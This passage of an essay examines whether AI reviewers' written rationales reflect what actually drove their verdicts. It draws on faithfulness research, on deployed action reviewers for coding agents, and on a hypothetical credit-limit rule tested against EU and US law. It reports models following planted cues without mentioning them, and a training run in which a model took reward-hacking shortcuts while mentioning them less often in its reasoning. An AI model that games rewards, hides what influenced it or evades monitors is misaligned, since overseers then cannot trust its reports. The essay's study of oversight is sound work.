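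*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a model's explanations match what drove its answers. It estimated how much each word of a question contributed to the model's answer and to the explanation the model wrote afterwards, then compared the two rankings. A score of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and 0 that they are unrelated. Two small Llama models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote five explanations for each answer, about 428,000 in total. On common-sense questions, the larger model's best explanation out of five scored 0.32 on average and its worst 0.05. Scores were about the same for right and wrong answers. The absolute scores mean little, because a second way of estimating each word's contribution gave the same model scores between 0.34 and 0.49. But the gap between best and worst is a problem for an overseer, who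 normally sees only one explanation of a verdict and cannot tell whether it is one of the better or worse ones.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, but that reasoning may not influence the verdict. The model may already be likely to approve at the first line and then write reasoning that leads to approval, in which case removing the reasoning would not change the verdict. Such a reviewer may also write a short rationale for the log after it has given the verdict.

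An organisation can also require the reviewer to derive its verdict from its reasons, by noting the evidence on each criterion, scoring the criteria from those notes, and adding up the scores. There is some evidence that this helps, from a kind of test explained below.

### Planting a cue

An experimenter can find out what influenced a model without looking inside it. They ask the same question twice, once with an added cue that should make no difference. If the answer changes, the cue changed it, and the experimenter then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

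In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention the cues that influence their answers. Some prompts included worked examples in which the first option was always correct, and in others the user suggested an answer. On 13 sets of reasoning problems, such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that had followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

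In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues describe a similar experiment on reasoning models. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and counted only the cases where the model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The remark about the senior engineer in the backup proposal is a hint of this kind, and an overseer who relied on the reviewer's own text would probably not learn of it.

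The models in both experiments are now old. A newer model may ignore a crude hint, and then the test cannot show whether its explanations are accurate. The test also covers only the cues the experimenter plants, so even if models rarely mention them, the result does not show how often their ordinary explanations are wrong.

AI reviewers resemble the models that companies use as judges to compare pieces of writing. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open models in this role. Mostly they had one language model write the same summary twice in different words, so that the judge had no good reason to prefer either. They then labelled each summary as the work of a language model or an older program.

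In one experiment, the researchers swapped the labels on the summaries and asked the judges for a verdict, then revealed the true labels and asked again. The judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases, although the summaries were the same. In another experiment, the researchers padded one summary with redundant sentences. Between 30 and 55 per cent of the judges' explanations then used language that matched the padding, for example by treating length as a merit.

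Making the judges reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before the verdict did not help. The share of such explanations rose to between 48 and 70 per cent, presumably because a list of criteria offers more places to put a preference that the judge already has. What did help was a procedure with a lock:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict.
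2. The notes become final, and the judge scores each criterion from the notes alone.
3. The verdict follows from the total of the scores, and the explanation has to refer to the notes.

Under this procedure, the share of explanations that matched the padding fell to between 15 and 26 per cent, and judges changed only 5 to 22 per cent of their verdicts after the labels were revealed. They also recognised 82 to 94 per cent of the equivalent pairs as ties, whereas judges that gave a direct verdict almost never did. The lock cannot stop a judge from quoting selectively, but it makes the verdict depend on text that others can check.

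Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries, used a program to measure how far an explanation matched a cue, and reported no margins of error. Some of their results are also hard to reconcile. Judges that gave a direct verdict hardly moved towards the wrong labels when first shown them, yet most changed their verdicts when the labels were corrected. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the procedure takes few resources and an organisation can try it on its own reviewer.

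### Changing the fact that the model cites

The second test changes the fact that the reviewer gave as its reason. If the stated reason for approval was that the files were more than 90 days old, the overseer changes the dates so that the files appear 30 days old and runs the review again. If the reviewer still approves, the files' age probably did not decide the matter.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied checks of this kind to explanations in fixed formats, such as a list of the words that mattered most. The faithfulness of the explanations depended heavily on the model and the task. The paper concluded that there was also no reason to trust freely worded explanations, which are harder to check.

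Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested some stated reasons by adding the information that a model said was missing. The models chose between several candidates on the basis of short profiles, then named one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. When asked which of two films had the director who died later, Llama-3.1-8B said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence stating that the director died in 2010 and asked again, and the model chose that film. When the added sentence was about a season of Chilean football instead, the model kept its original choice. The 2010 date was false, but the model's stated reason was only that the profile did not mention the death.

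In the first part of the study, three models answered 387 such questions with four options each. Rastogi found that on 25 questions, only the relevant added sentence made the model switch to the film or person it had ruled out, while on 7, only the irrelevant one did. This is a ratio of 3.57, with a margin of error from 1.54 to 8.26. On the other 355 questions, the two sentences had the same effect. The stated reason therefore had some influence on the models' choices, but supplying the missing fact rarely made a difference that an irrelevant sentence did not.

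Even this result is fragile, since it did not recur with three other models or when the original three had six options. Rastogi designed the study mainly to test whether the same fact would also shift the choice when added to an option the model had never mentioned. In the first part, that effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The clearest result, which did not concern the content of reasons, was that in the six-option part an irrelevant sentence attracted the model more when it appeared in the profile of the rival the model had named than in another profile.

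All six models were small. The study also shows how easily such measurements go wrong. In 17 per cent of the responses that could be checked, an early version of the program that read the models' answers returned the option the model had rejected. Without correcting this error, Rastogi would have reported six significant effects instead of four.

A simpler finding may be more useful to overseers. In about 32 per cent of the model's specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. A reader or another program can catch this error without running the model again, by comparing the reason with the profile, much as a court compares an agency's reasons with the record.

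A model's answers also vary somewhat from one run to the next, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can be enough to change one. An altered text may also cause a refusal simply because it is unnatural. Rastogi avoided variation between runs by using settings under which the models always repeated their answers, and added the irrelevant sentence as a comparison to account for the effect of unnatural text.

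An overseer can run a similar test. Suppose the reviewer approves the backup deletion in 18 of 20 runs. Without the remark about the senior engineer, it approves in 5 of 20, and without an unrelated sentence of the same length, it approves in 17 of 20. The remark clearly made approval more likely. A single run with the remark deleted would have been weak evidence, because the reviewer occasionally refuses the original proposal too.

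### Predicting the next verdict

The third test measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases, so it suits someone who supervises an AI reviewer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used it on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and judged explanations more favourably than the other studies did.

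They gave each model a short profile, for example of a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. Other language models, acting as readers, then had to guess what the first model would predict for a similar profile that differed in at most two features. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the readers' accuracy without the explanation and *B* their accuracy with it, the score is

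(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

If readers guess 70 per cent of the cases correctly without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 0.3. A score of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative score means it misled the readers.

Over 7,000 pairs of profiles, every model's explanations reduced readers' mistakes. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the best explanations removed about a third of the mistakes. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack.

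That is hard to reconcile with the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues, who argue that a model has no information about the process that produced its answer. Both could be right if a model's explanation draws on the same tendencies that will shape its next answer. The explanation would then predict later verdicts well without describing how the model reached this one. That would be enough for an overseer who wants to know what the reviewer will approve next, but it might not be enough for a customer entitled to know the principles actually applied to their data.

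The same experiment shows how an explanation can mislead. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five readers of the explanation guessed wrong. For the large commercial models the figure was roughly 6 to 8 per cent. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Anyone who read only the first answer would have thought that the victims' sex was irrelevant.

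A neutral principle that hides the influence of sex would be a very bad reason for a lender to give, but such cases were not the main pattern. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were no more common after a change of sex or race than otherwise. They were about 1.4 times as common after a change in education, which ought to affect the prediction. The misleading explanations seemed to come from difficulty putting complicated judgments into words rather than from a tendency to conceal prejudice.

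These results justify reading a reviewer's rationales, but not sending them unchecked to people who have a legal right to accurate reasons. Explanations that are informative on average can be wrong in a particular case, and each person is entitled to accurate reasons in their own case. The profiles also had only about a dozen features and two possible answers, so they were far simpler than a real loan file or a plan to move a hospital's database.

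### A true reason that does not help

A language model may also explain a decision that it did not make. For instance, a benefits agency's software might apply the rules while a language model writes the letter. Researchers can then calculate the true reasons exactly from the rules and compare them with the letter. Arunkumar did this and found that a letter can be accurate but useless to the person who receives it.

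In one test case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home that it could live in. Either fact is enough to exclude it. The model Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets were above the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the agency will refuse again because of the home.

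Arunkumar calls an explanation valid for recourse if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. Whether an explanation meets this test depends on the sufficient reasons for the refusal, meaning those that are each enough on their own. This family has two, its assets and its home.

1. Suppose the explanation leaves one sufficient reason out entirely. Whatever the person changes among the cited facts, that reason remains complete, and a complete reason is enough for a refusal. The explanation offers no recourse.
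2. Suppose the explanation cites at least one changeable fact from every sufficient reason. The facts it does not cite then contain no complete reason, so they do not force a refusal. Some change to the cited facts must therefore lead to an approval.

An explanation thus offers recourse exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from each sufficient reason. Mathematicians call such a set of facts a hitting set. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so an explanation that gives only one of them can't offer recourse, even if it is accurate. If every reason for a refusal included the same changeable fact, such as the applicant's role in a project, giving one reason would be enough.

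The argument can be used to predict, from the rules alone, where explanations will fail. Arunkumar adapted seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, at least 95 per cent of the refusals with several reasons had no single reason that offered recourse. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, and one reason was always enough for recourse.

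Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals under these rules. Another model extracted the facts each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing them could reverse the decision. The author checked 200 of the extractions by hand. The hand reading and the model's led to the same result in 95 per cent of them.

Checking whether the reasons in a refusal letter are true does not always show whether the letter is useful. Arunkumar tested this check on pairs of explanations, one that offered recourse and one that did not, and counted how often the check scored the useful one higher. It did so 93 per cent of the time for the smaller models when a refusal had one reason, but only 49 per cent of the time when there were several, which is about what chance would give.

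Language models acting as judges made the same mistake. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a high mark, and the marks did little to show which ones were useful. When asked instead whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, the best of the three judges picked the useful explanation 97 per cent of the time, and the weakest did so 67 per cent of the time.

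Stronger models wrote better explanations. On refusals with several grounds, the five frontier models offered recourse in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 23 to 70 per cent for models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. The frontier models' average fell to 84 per cent when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Asking for every applicable rule improved the explanations from all 14 open models that had room to improve, but made the letters longer. Asking a model what the person should change made little difference.

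A letter that cites the right facts may still give the wrong advice about them. Thirteen models wrote directly to the applicant, and Arunkumar reran the rules with exactly the changes they proposed. The advice worked in 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so these percentages do not show how often real applicants receive useless letters. But the underlying problem does not depend on the sample, and it applies to credit. If a lender refuses anyone who fails any one of six fixed rules, an applicant who fails all six could receive a letter with four accurate reasons, correct all four, and still not get the loan. Regulation B's preference for at most four reasons suits a points system but not a set of separate cut-offs.

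The argument also means that if someone changes the cited fact and the verdict stays the same, the cited reason may have played no part, or another reason may have been enough without it. Rastogi's example of the director's date of death is ambiguous in this way, because a model might sensibly object that the date is missing and still reject the film when the date turns out to be too early.

For approvals, the test errs in the other direction. The rationale for the backup deletion cites two facts, and it would pass on both because changing either would lead a rule system to refuse. It would pass even though it omits the other seven facts. The test can expose a false reason for an approval but cannot show that a reason is missing.

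### When someone grades the reasons

If a model's stated reasons are a useful but imperfect guide to its real ones, training might improve them, depending on what the training rewards.

Developers train models partly by rewarding good solutions to tasks, and a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as rewriting a test so that it passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

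According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, references to shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

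If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end. The number left out of the written reasoning roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Someone who monitored only that reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts at the end, although the total had risen.

Dragan and Popa present this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An organisation would create the same pressure if it scored its reviewer's rationales and retrained the model until overseers liked them. The reviewer could learn to leave out the remark about the senior engineer while still relying on it. Overseers can still act on a bad rationale without rewarding the model for its wording, by correcting the policy, blocking that kind of proposal or retraining the model on better verdicts.

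Admoni and colleagues tried the more promising approach of rewarding explanations that match the decision rather than ones that read well. For each answer, they took the explanations that matched best and worst out of the five and trained the models to prefer the best. The match improved, even on question sets the models had not trained on, and the answers remained as accurate as before. But the improvement did not carry over from one way of estimating each word's contribution to the other, so the models had learned to satisfy one measure of faithfulness without necessarily becoming faithful.

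### Officials rationalise too

One could reply that all this asks too much of a machine, since people do not report the true causes of their decisions either. There is good evidence for this. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and nobody mentioned position. When asked whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

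Judges' written reasons can also leave out what influenced their decisions. For *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether the precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics had a large one. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not those characteristics. The sample was small, but the judges behaved much like Turpin's models, which followed the planted cue and gave other reasons for their answers.

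So the law cannot count on people to give a faithful account of what moved them to a decision. Credit law and the GDPR require one anyway, and a loan officer who gives a false reason breaks the rule just as a model's owner does. Courts reviewing agencies mostly do not look for one, because they shield officials' thinking from questions. If a language model takes over work that people now do, the fair comparison is with those people, not with someone who always reports their reasons accurately.

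A model's reasons are easier to test than a judge's in one respect, because a company can rerun the model on altered facts, whereas a judge cannot forget a case. Spamann and Klöhn had to give each version of their case to different judges, so they could show that sympathy influenced the group, but not whether it decided any one judge's vote. If a company has kept the proposal, the instructions and the version of the model, it can find out in an afternoon whether the model would have approved the proposal without a particular remark.

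It can even skip the model's own account and construct the reasons from reruns, by varying each fact and listing those that change the verdict. This is close to the kind of statement that the CJEU suggested to the Vienna court. When several facts are each enough for the verdict, changing one at a time won't reveal them, so one also has to vary facts in combination. Ten facts that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, which takes 20,480 runs at 20 runs each. A lender might consider that worthwhile as an occasional audit of a model that reads applications. A 50-page proposal with hundreds of relevant facts has far too many combinations to test, so somebody has to choose which facts to vary. The model's stated reasons are a sensible place to start, because Mayne and colleagues found that they contain information that an outside model does not supply.

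In another respect, the model is riskier than a human judge. A judge's hidden sympathy affects only that judge's cases, and other judges have other weaknesses. An organisation may use the same model for every review, so a remark that works once works everywhere, and an agent that proposes thousands of actions has many chances to find it. A company that excused a model's unfaithful rationales on the ground that people give them too would also have to show that it had rerun the model to check its decisions, since the ability to do this is the main reason a model is easier to check than a person.

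## One AI approval tested against each set of rules

A hypothetical lender has 180,000 credit card customers in the United States and the European Union. The AI agent that maintains its lending rules proposes a new one. The rule would cut a customer's credit limit if the salary paid into their account with the lender over the past three months is more than 25 per cent lower than a year earlier and their card balance is above 40 per cent of the limit. The new limit would be 60 per cent of the old one, or the current balance if that is higher. The rule would apply to 4,000 customers, 2,600 in the US and 1,400 in the EU. The agent adds that the head of credit risk wants the change in place by Friday.

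An AI reviewer approves the proposal and writes: "The change passes its tests, matches credit policy and affects 4,000 accounts." Another system then cuts the limits without any person having read the proposal or the rationale.

### One approval and 4,000 cuts

The reviewer made one decision, to approve the rule, and the rule then cut 4,000 limits. EU data protection law and US credit law apply to the cuts, but neither gives anyone a right to know why the reviewer approved the rule.

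For the EU customers, each cut is probably a solely automated decision. No person took part, and the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines give a cut in a credit card limit as an example of a significant effect. A customer who asks is therefore entitled under Article 15 to an explanation of the procedure and principles the lender actually applied.

Suppose a customer has a limit of €5,000 and a balance of €2,400, and their monthly salary fell from €3,000 to €2,100. The salary is 30 per cent lower and the balance is 48 per cent of the limit, so the rule cuts the limit to €3,000. The lender can explain this and add that the customer would have kept the old limit with a salary of €2,250 or a balance of €2,000. A language model wrote the rule, but an ordinary program applied it, so the lender does not have to explain how any model works. Explaining the decision would be much harder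 if the agent had picked the 4,000 customers by reading their account histories.

The customer might argue that the explanation should also cover the approval, since no limit would have fallen without it. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU extended Article 22 to an earlier step, but that step produced a score for a particular person. The reviewer assessed a rule and may not have looked at any individual customer's data, so Article 15 probably does not cover the reviewer's reasons.

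In the US, each cut is an adverse action under Regulation B. The exemption for changes to nearly all accounts of the same class does not apply, because the lender's rule covers about 2 per cent of accounts. The exemption for accounts that are inactive or in arrears does not apply either, because the lender's rule depends on salary and balance. The lender has 30 days after the cuts to send 2,600 notices, each with the principal reasons or an offer to supply them.

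The French list, *State Farm*, *Chenery* and *Dover* apply to public bodies, and so to this lender only by analogy. The three court cases are still the better guide to the approval itself, because they concern whether a decision-maker justified its choice.

### The three clauses under each standard

If the lender pasted the reviewer's sentence into its reply to an EU customer, the reply would be concise and in plain language, as the GDPR requires. It would fail the GDPR's other requirements because it mentions neither the rule nor the customer's data. It would also fail as a US notice, because "matches credit policy" only refers to an internal policy, which is not enough under Regulation B. The sentence also contains none of the four items on the French list.

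The reviewer's sentence does better as a reason for the approval than as an explanation to customers, for whom it was not written. Like the Comptroller's curt letter about the Hartsville bank, it commits the lender to grounds that others can test. Overseers can look up the test results, compare the rule with the policy and count the accounts. The reviewer also wrote it before the other system cut the limits, so it satisfies *Chenery*. But under *Chenery* the lender would also be limited to these three grounds. If the policy turned out to require a month's warning before any cut, the lender could not save the approval by arguing that it had expected a recession.

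The sentence fails under *State Farm* because it doesn't connect the facts to the choice. The tests show that the program changes the right limits, but not that these customers are likely to stop paying. The number of accounts is, if anything, a reason for caution. The reviewer also missed an important part of the problem. When a customer moves their salary to another bank, the lender's data show an income of zero, and the rule cuts their limit even though they may be earning more than before. If the lender's policy already allows staff to ask for up-to-date income before a cut, the reviewer ignored an obvious alternative, as the road safety agency did with airbags.

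Under *Dover*, the result depends on which duty one applies to the reviewer. The common law duty arose because the committee approved a controversial scheme against its officers' advice. Nobody opposed the credit rule, and it matches policy, so by strict comparison the reviewer owes no reasons. But nobody outside the lender knew about the rule, so nobody outside could have opposed it. The regulations on projects with significant environmental effects are a better comparison because they require a statement of the main reasons and of measures to reduce serious harm, whether or not anyone objects. The reviewer's sentence contains no such measures.

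| Standard | What triggers it? | Do the three clauses say enough? | Must they be true of the process? | Who checks? | What follows if they fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 GDPR | a request from an EU customer | no, they omit the rule and the customer's data | yes | data protection authority or court | order to explain, fine or compensation |
| Regulation B | each cut to a US customer's limit | no, they cite only policy | yes | supervisors, or a court if a customer sues | compensation and possibly punitive damages |
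| French list, by analogy | a request | no, all four items are missing | yes | documents commission, then court | order to disclose |
| *State Farm* and *Chenery*, by analogy | a lawsuit by someone the decision harms | partly, they are timely and testable but ignore alternatives | usually not | court, using the record | new decision, often after cancellation |
| *Dover*, by analogy | an approval with significant effects on others | no, they ignore the harm | they must leave no genuine doubt about why | court | cancellation |

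The two laws that protect customers require lenders to give true reasons, but a violation would not restore anyone's credit limit. The standards that could undo the approval do not bind private lenders.

### A rationale that would pass

The record below follows the strictest requirement on each point. Its figures, like the rest of the case, are invented. The reviewer has to complete the record before the other system acts, and ideally it writes the evidence first and the verdict last.

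| Part | What the reviewer records | Can overseers verify it without trusting the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Approve version 3 of the rule for 3,390 accounts. Return 610 accounts to the agent. | Yes, by counting the accounts |
| Evidence | Over the past two years, 9 per cent of customers who met both conditions missed three payments within a year, against 3 per cent of other customers. Source: the repayment database; the query is attached. | Yes, by running the query again |
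| Tests | All 212 software tests passed. They cover the calculation of new limits, not the customers' risk. | Yes, from the test log |
| Policy | Section 4.2 allows cuts after a fall in income if the lender has two months of data, the new limit covers the balance and the customer has no payment plan. All 3,390 accounts meet these conditions. | Yes, with a short program |
| Reasons for customers | "Your salary payments fell by more than 25 per cent" and "Your balance is above 40 per cent of your limit", with the customer's own figures and the figures that would have avoided the cut. | Yes, by recalculating each account |
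| Alternatives | Ask for current income first: chosen for the 610 accounts where salary payments stopped entirely, because the customers may have changed banks. Freeze limits without cutting them: rejected, because customers could still borrow up to the old limit. | Partly |
| Objection | A separate model objected that the rule will catch parents on leave. Answer: their income really is lower, and the measure below limits the harm. | Partly |
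| Limits on harm | Restore the old limit if salary recovers within six months. Let any customer ask a person to review the cut. | Yes, by checking that the system does this |
| Not checked | Whether the rule affects women more than men. Whether lower limits cause customers to miss payments. | Partly |
| What would have changed the verdict | Refuse if these customers missed payments no more often than others, or if any policy condition failed. | Yes, by changing the figure and rerunning the review |

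The requirements to record evidence and alternatives come from *State Farm*, and the requirement to record limits on harm comes from *Dover*. The reasons given to customers would satisfy Regulation B, and those reasons together with the rule would answer an Article 15 request. The policy row lists each condition because an approval needs a supporting fact for every rule that could have blocked it.

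The verdict has also changed. Once the reviewer had to address the alternative of asking customers about their income, it needed the number of salaries that had stopped completely, and it could no longer approve all 4,000 cuts. A model might still fill in the table without looking anything up, but then the query would return different numbers from those in the table, or no query would exist.

Overseers can only partly verify three rows. They can judge the arguments about alternatives and parental leave on their merits, but cannot tell from the text whether those arguments influenced the verdict. The list of things the reviewer did not check is harder to judge. A log of the files the reviewer opened can show that the list is false, for example if the reviewer claims to have read the policy but never opened it, but cannot show that the list is complete. A reviewer could also name two harmless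 omissions to appear candid and leave out a serious one.

Even this record lacks several things that none of the five standards asks for and that matter when the decider is a language model:

- the exact model version and settings, because the reviewer may behave differently after an update;
- the full instructions, including the lender's review policy as it stood that day;
- the results of rerunning the review on altered proposals;
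- a report of what the other system did, so that overseers can compare the accounts it changed with the 3,390 that the reviewer approved.

Colorado's AI law comes closest to the first item, since a person can ask for the system's version after an adverse outcome. The third item is the most informative. The lender could rerun the review without the remark about the head of credit risk, as in the test of the backup approval, and might find that the reviewer usually refuses without it. The remark appears in neither the three clauses nor the long record. A separate program should do the reruns, so the result doesn't depend on the reviewer's own account. A few dozen runs of a language model are a small expense for a decision that cuts thousands of credit limits.

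### What deployed reviewers record

Two widely used AI reviewers check the actions of coding agents. One checks OpenAI's agent, Codex, which works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's computer, and needs permission to act outside it. A feature called Auto-review sends Codex's requests for permission to the reviewer, a second AI agent, instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees a condensed transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, Codex's commands and their results, and the proposed action. It can look up missing facts but rarely does. It then returns a verdict with a rationale.

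As Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, described it in April, the record had four fields:

- a status, such as approved or denied;
- a risk level from low to critical;
- a rating of how far the user had authorised the action;
- a rationale in free text.

Only the status was required, so a valid record could show an approval without reasons. Codex saves the transcripts of review sessions on the user's computer by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it sends logs to a company's own monitoring system only if the company turns this on.

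For the credit rule, such a record might read "approved, high risk, medium authorisation", followed by the three clauses. The authorisation rating is useful because it would prompt an overseer to ask why the reviewer thought anyone had authorised the change. The format has no separate fields for conditions checked, alternatives or gaps, but a reviewer could mention them in the free text. The saved transcript partly makes up for this because it can show which files the reviewer opened.

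OpenAI's security staff rely more on such surrounding evidence than on rationales. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that when monitoring software reports something unusual, an AI system examines the original request, the commands, the approval decisions and the results, and staff review its analysis. Courts use an administrative record in a similar way.

Codex also has a separate function that reviews code changes. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, it follows guidelines that the team has written. On the code-hosting site GitHub, OpenAI says, it flags only problems in the two priority classes P0 and P1. A review without comments therefore means that the model reported no P0 or P1 problem, and it doesn't list what the model examined. The sample text of a finished review in OpenAI's *Codex App Server* begins "Looks solid overall..." This is placeholder text for software developers,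 but an overseer could not test a sentence like it.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar reviewer called the auto mode classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it reads the user's messages, the project's instructions and most of the agent's commands, but normally not their results. Anthropic leaves the results out so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. In the lender's case, the classifier would see that the agent had run the tests, but not whether they passed, unless someone had set up a channel to tell it. Without that channel, it could not honestly write the first of the three clauses.

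The classifier's records also contain less text. When it blocks an action, the agent usually receives the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier" instead of an explanation. Anthropic lists four possible values for the classifier's verdict in the logs of Cowork, its agent for office tasks: "allow", "block", "no_verdict" and "unavailable". Cowork denies the action for the last two. The log can also include the name of the classifier's rule if the company chooses to collect it. The log entry for permission decisions in Claude Code, which Anthropic describes field by field, has no field for a written reason.

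Unlike the longer record, "allow" gives no reasons, so it cannot mislead anyone with a plausible story. Companies can supply some of the missing material by printing the classifier's rules, including their own additions, as Anthropic explains, and saving a dated copy. They also need to record which model the classifier used, because it runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model the user has chosen for the agent, and Anthropic can substitute another model from its own servers.

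Both companies make refusals easier to examine than approvals, as the laws about credit and benefits do. Claude Code lists recently denied actions for the user to review, and Codex returns the rationale for a denial to the agent so that it can find a safer way. The practical reason is the number of approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713. Nobody would read 713 ten-part records, most of them about routine network requests.

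A company could require the long record only for actions with large effects. An ordinary program can count how many customers a change affects and require the long record if there are more than, say, 50. The company should not rely solely on the reviewer's own risk rating, because a reviewer that misjudges an action may also underrate its risk.

### Whether testing makes reasons unnecessary

Some people would spend the effort on measuring how often the reviewer is wrong rather than on its reasons. They argue that if tests show it rarely approves anything harmful, its reasons add nothing, just as Coglianese thinks an agency can rely on a tool it has validated. Vaughan (2026), in *RADAR at Meta*, reports that Meta's automatic reviewer examined more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 into use. These caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate for code that people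 had reviewed. The comparison probably makes the reviewer look safer than it is, since a reviewer designed to take risk into account will tend to approve the safer changes. Even so, reading 331,000 rationales would not give anyone comparable evidence of how safe its approvals are.

This objection is right for small, frequent and reversible actions. A lender whose AI reviewer approves thousands of minor software changes should test the reviewer on samples and read its rationales mainly when something goes wrong.

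Judging the reviewer by its track record works badly for a change like the credit rule, because the lender makes too few such changes. Suppose it adopts 60 of these rules in a year and none causes harm. If the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful rule with probability *p* each time, the chance of 60 harmless approvals in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.049. A year without harm is therefore compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a reviewer that makes a harmful mistake in about one approval in 20. Lowering this upper limit on the error rate to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless approvals in a row, or 50 years at the same pace.

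The lender could speed this up by inventing faulty proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches. OpenAI does this because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous requests. In such tests Auto-review refused 90.3 per cent of the actions in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings, and 99.3 per cent of those in which hostile text had misled the agent. But invented proposals contain only the faults that someone thought of, so if nobody at the lender had realised that customers move their salaries to other banks, no test would cover it. Overseers at least have a chance of noticing such a fault if the reviewer has to list what it did not check.

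An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. The figure of 99.3 per cent covers three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included others, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data, it fell to 90.2 per cent. They explain that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to matter, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. That may well be correct, but to find out, someone had to judge whether each approval was justified. The 99.1 per cent approval rate on real traffic comes from requests that users had themselves approved, and the same article warns that users sometimes approve commands they do not fully understand. The rate therefore shows that the reviewer seldom blocks requests users have approved, but not how many of those requests it should have blocked.

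Tests can show how much the lender should trust the reviewer. But as with an agency's validated tool, good results do not replace the reasons that the 2,600 notices must give the people affected.

### Whether longer rationales only persuade

The other objection, which several experiments support, is that more reasons make overseers more trusting without making them better at finding mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice than alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

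Chenglei Si, Navita Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to check factual claims. Some read a language model's explanation, and others read passages from an encyclopedia. Those who read explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe explanations that were wrong. Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced this tendency but did not make them clearly more accurate than the passages did.

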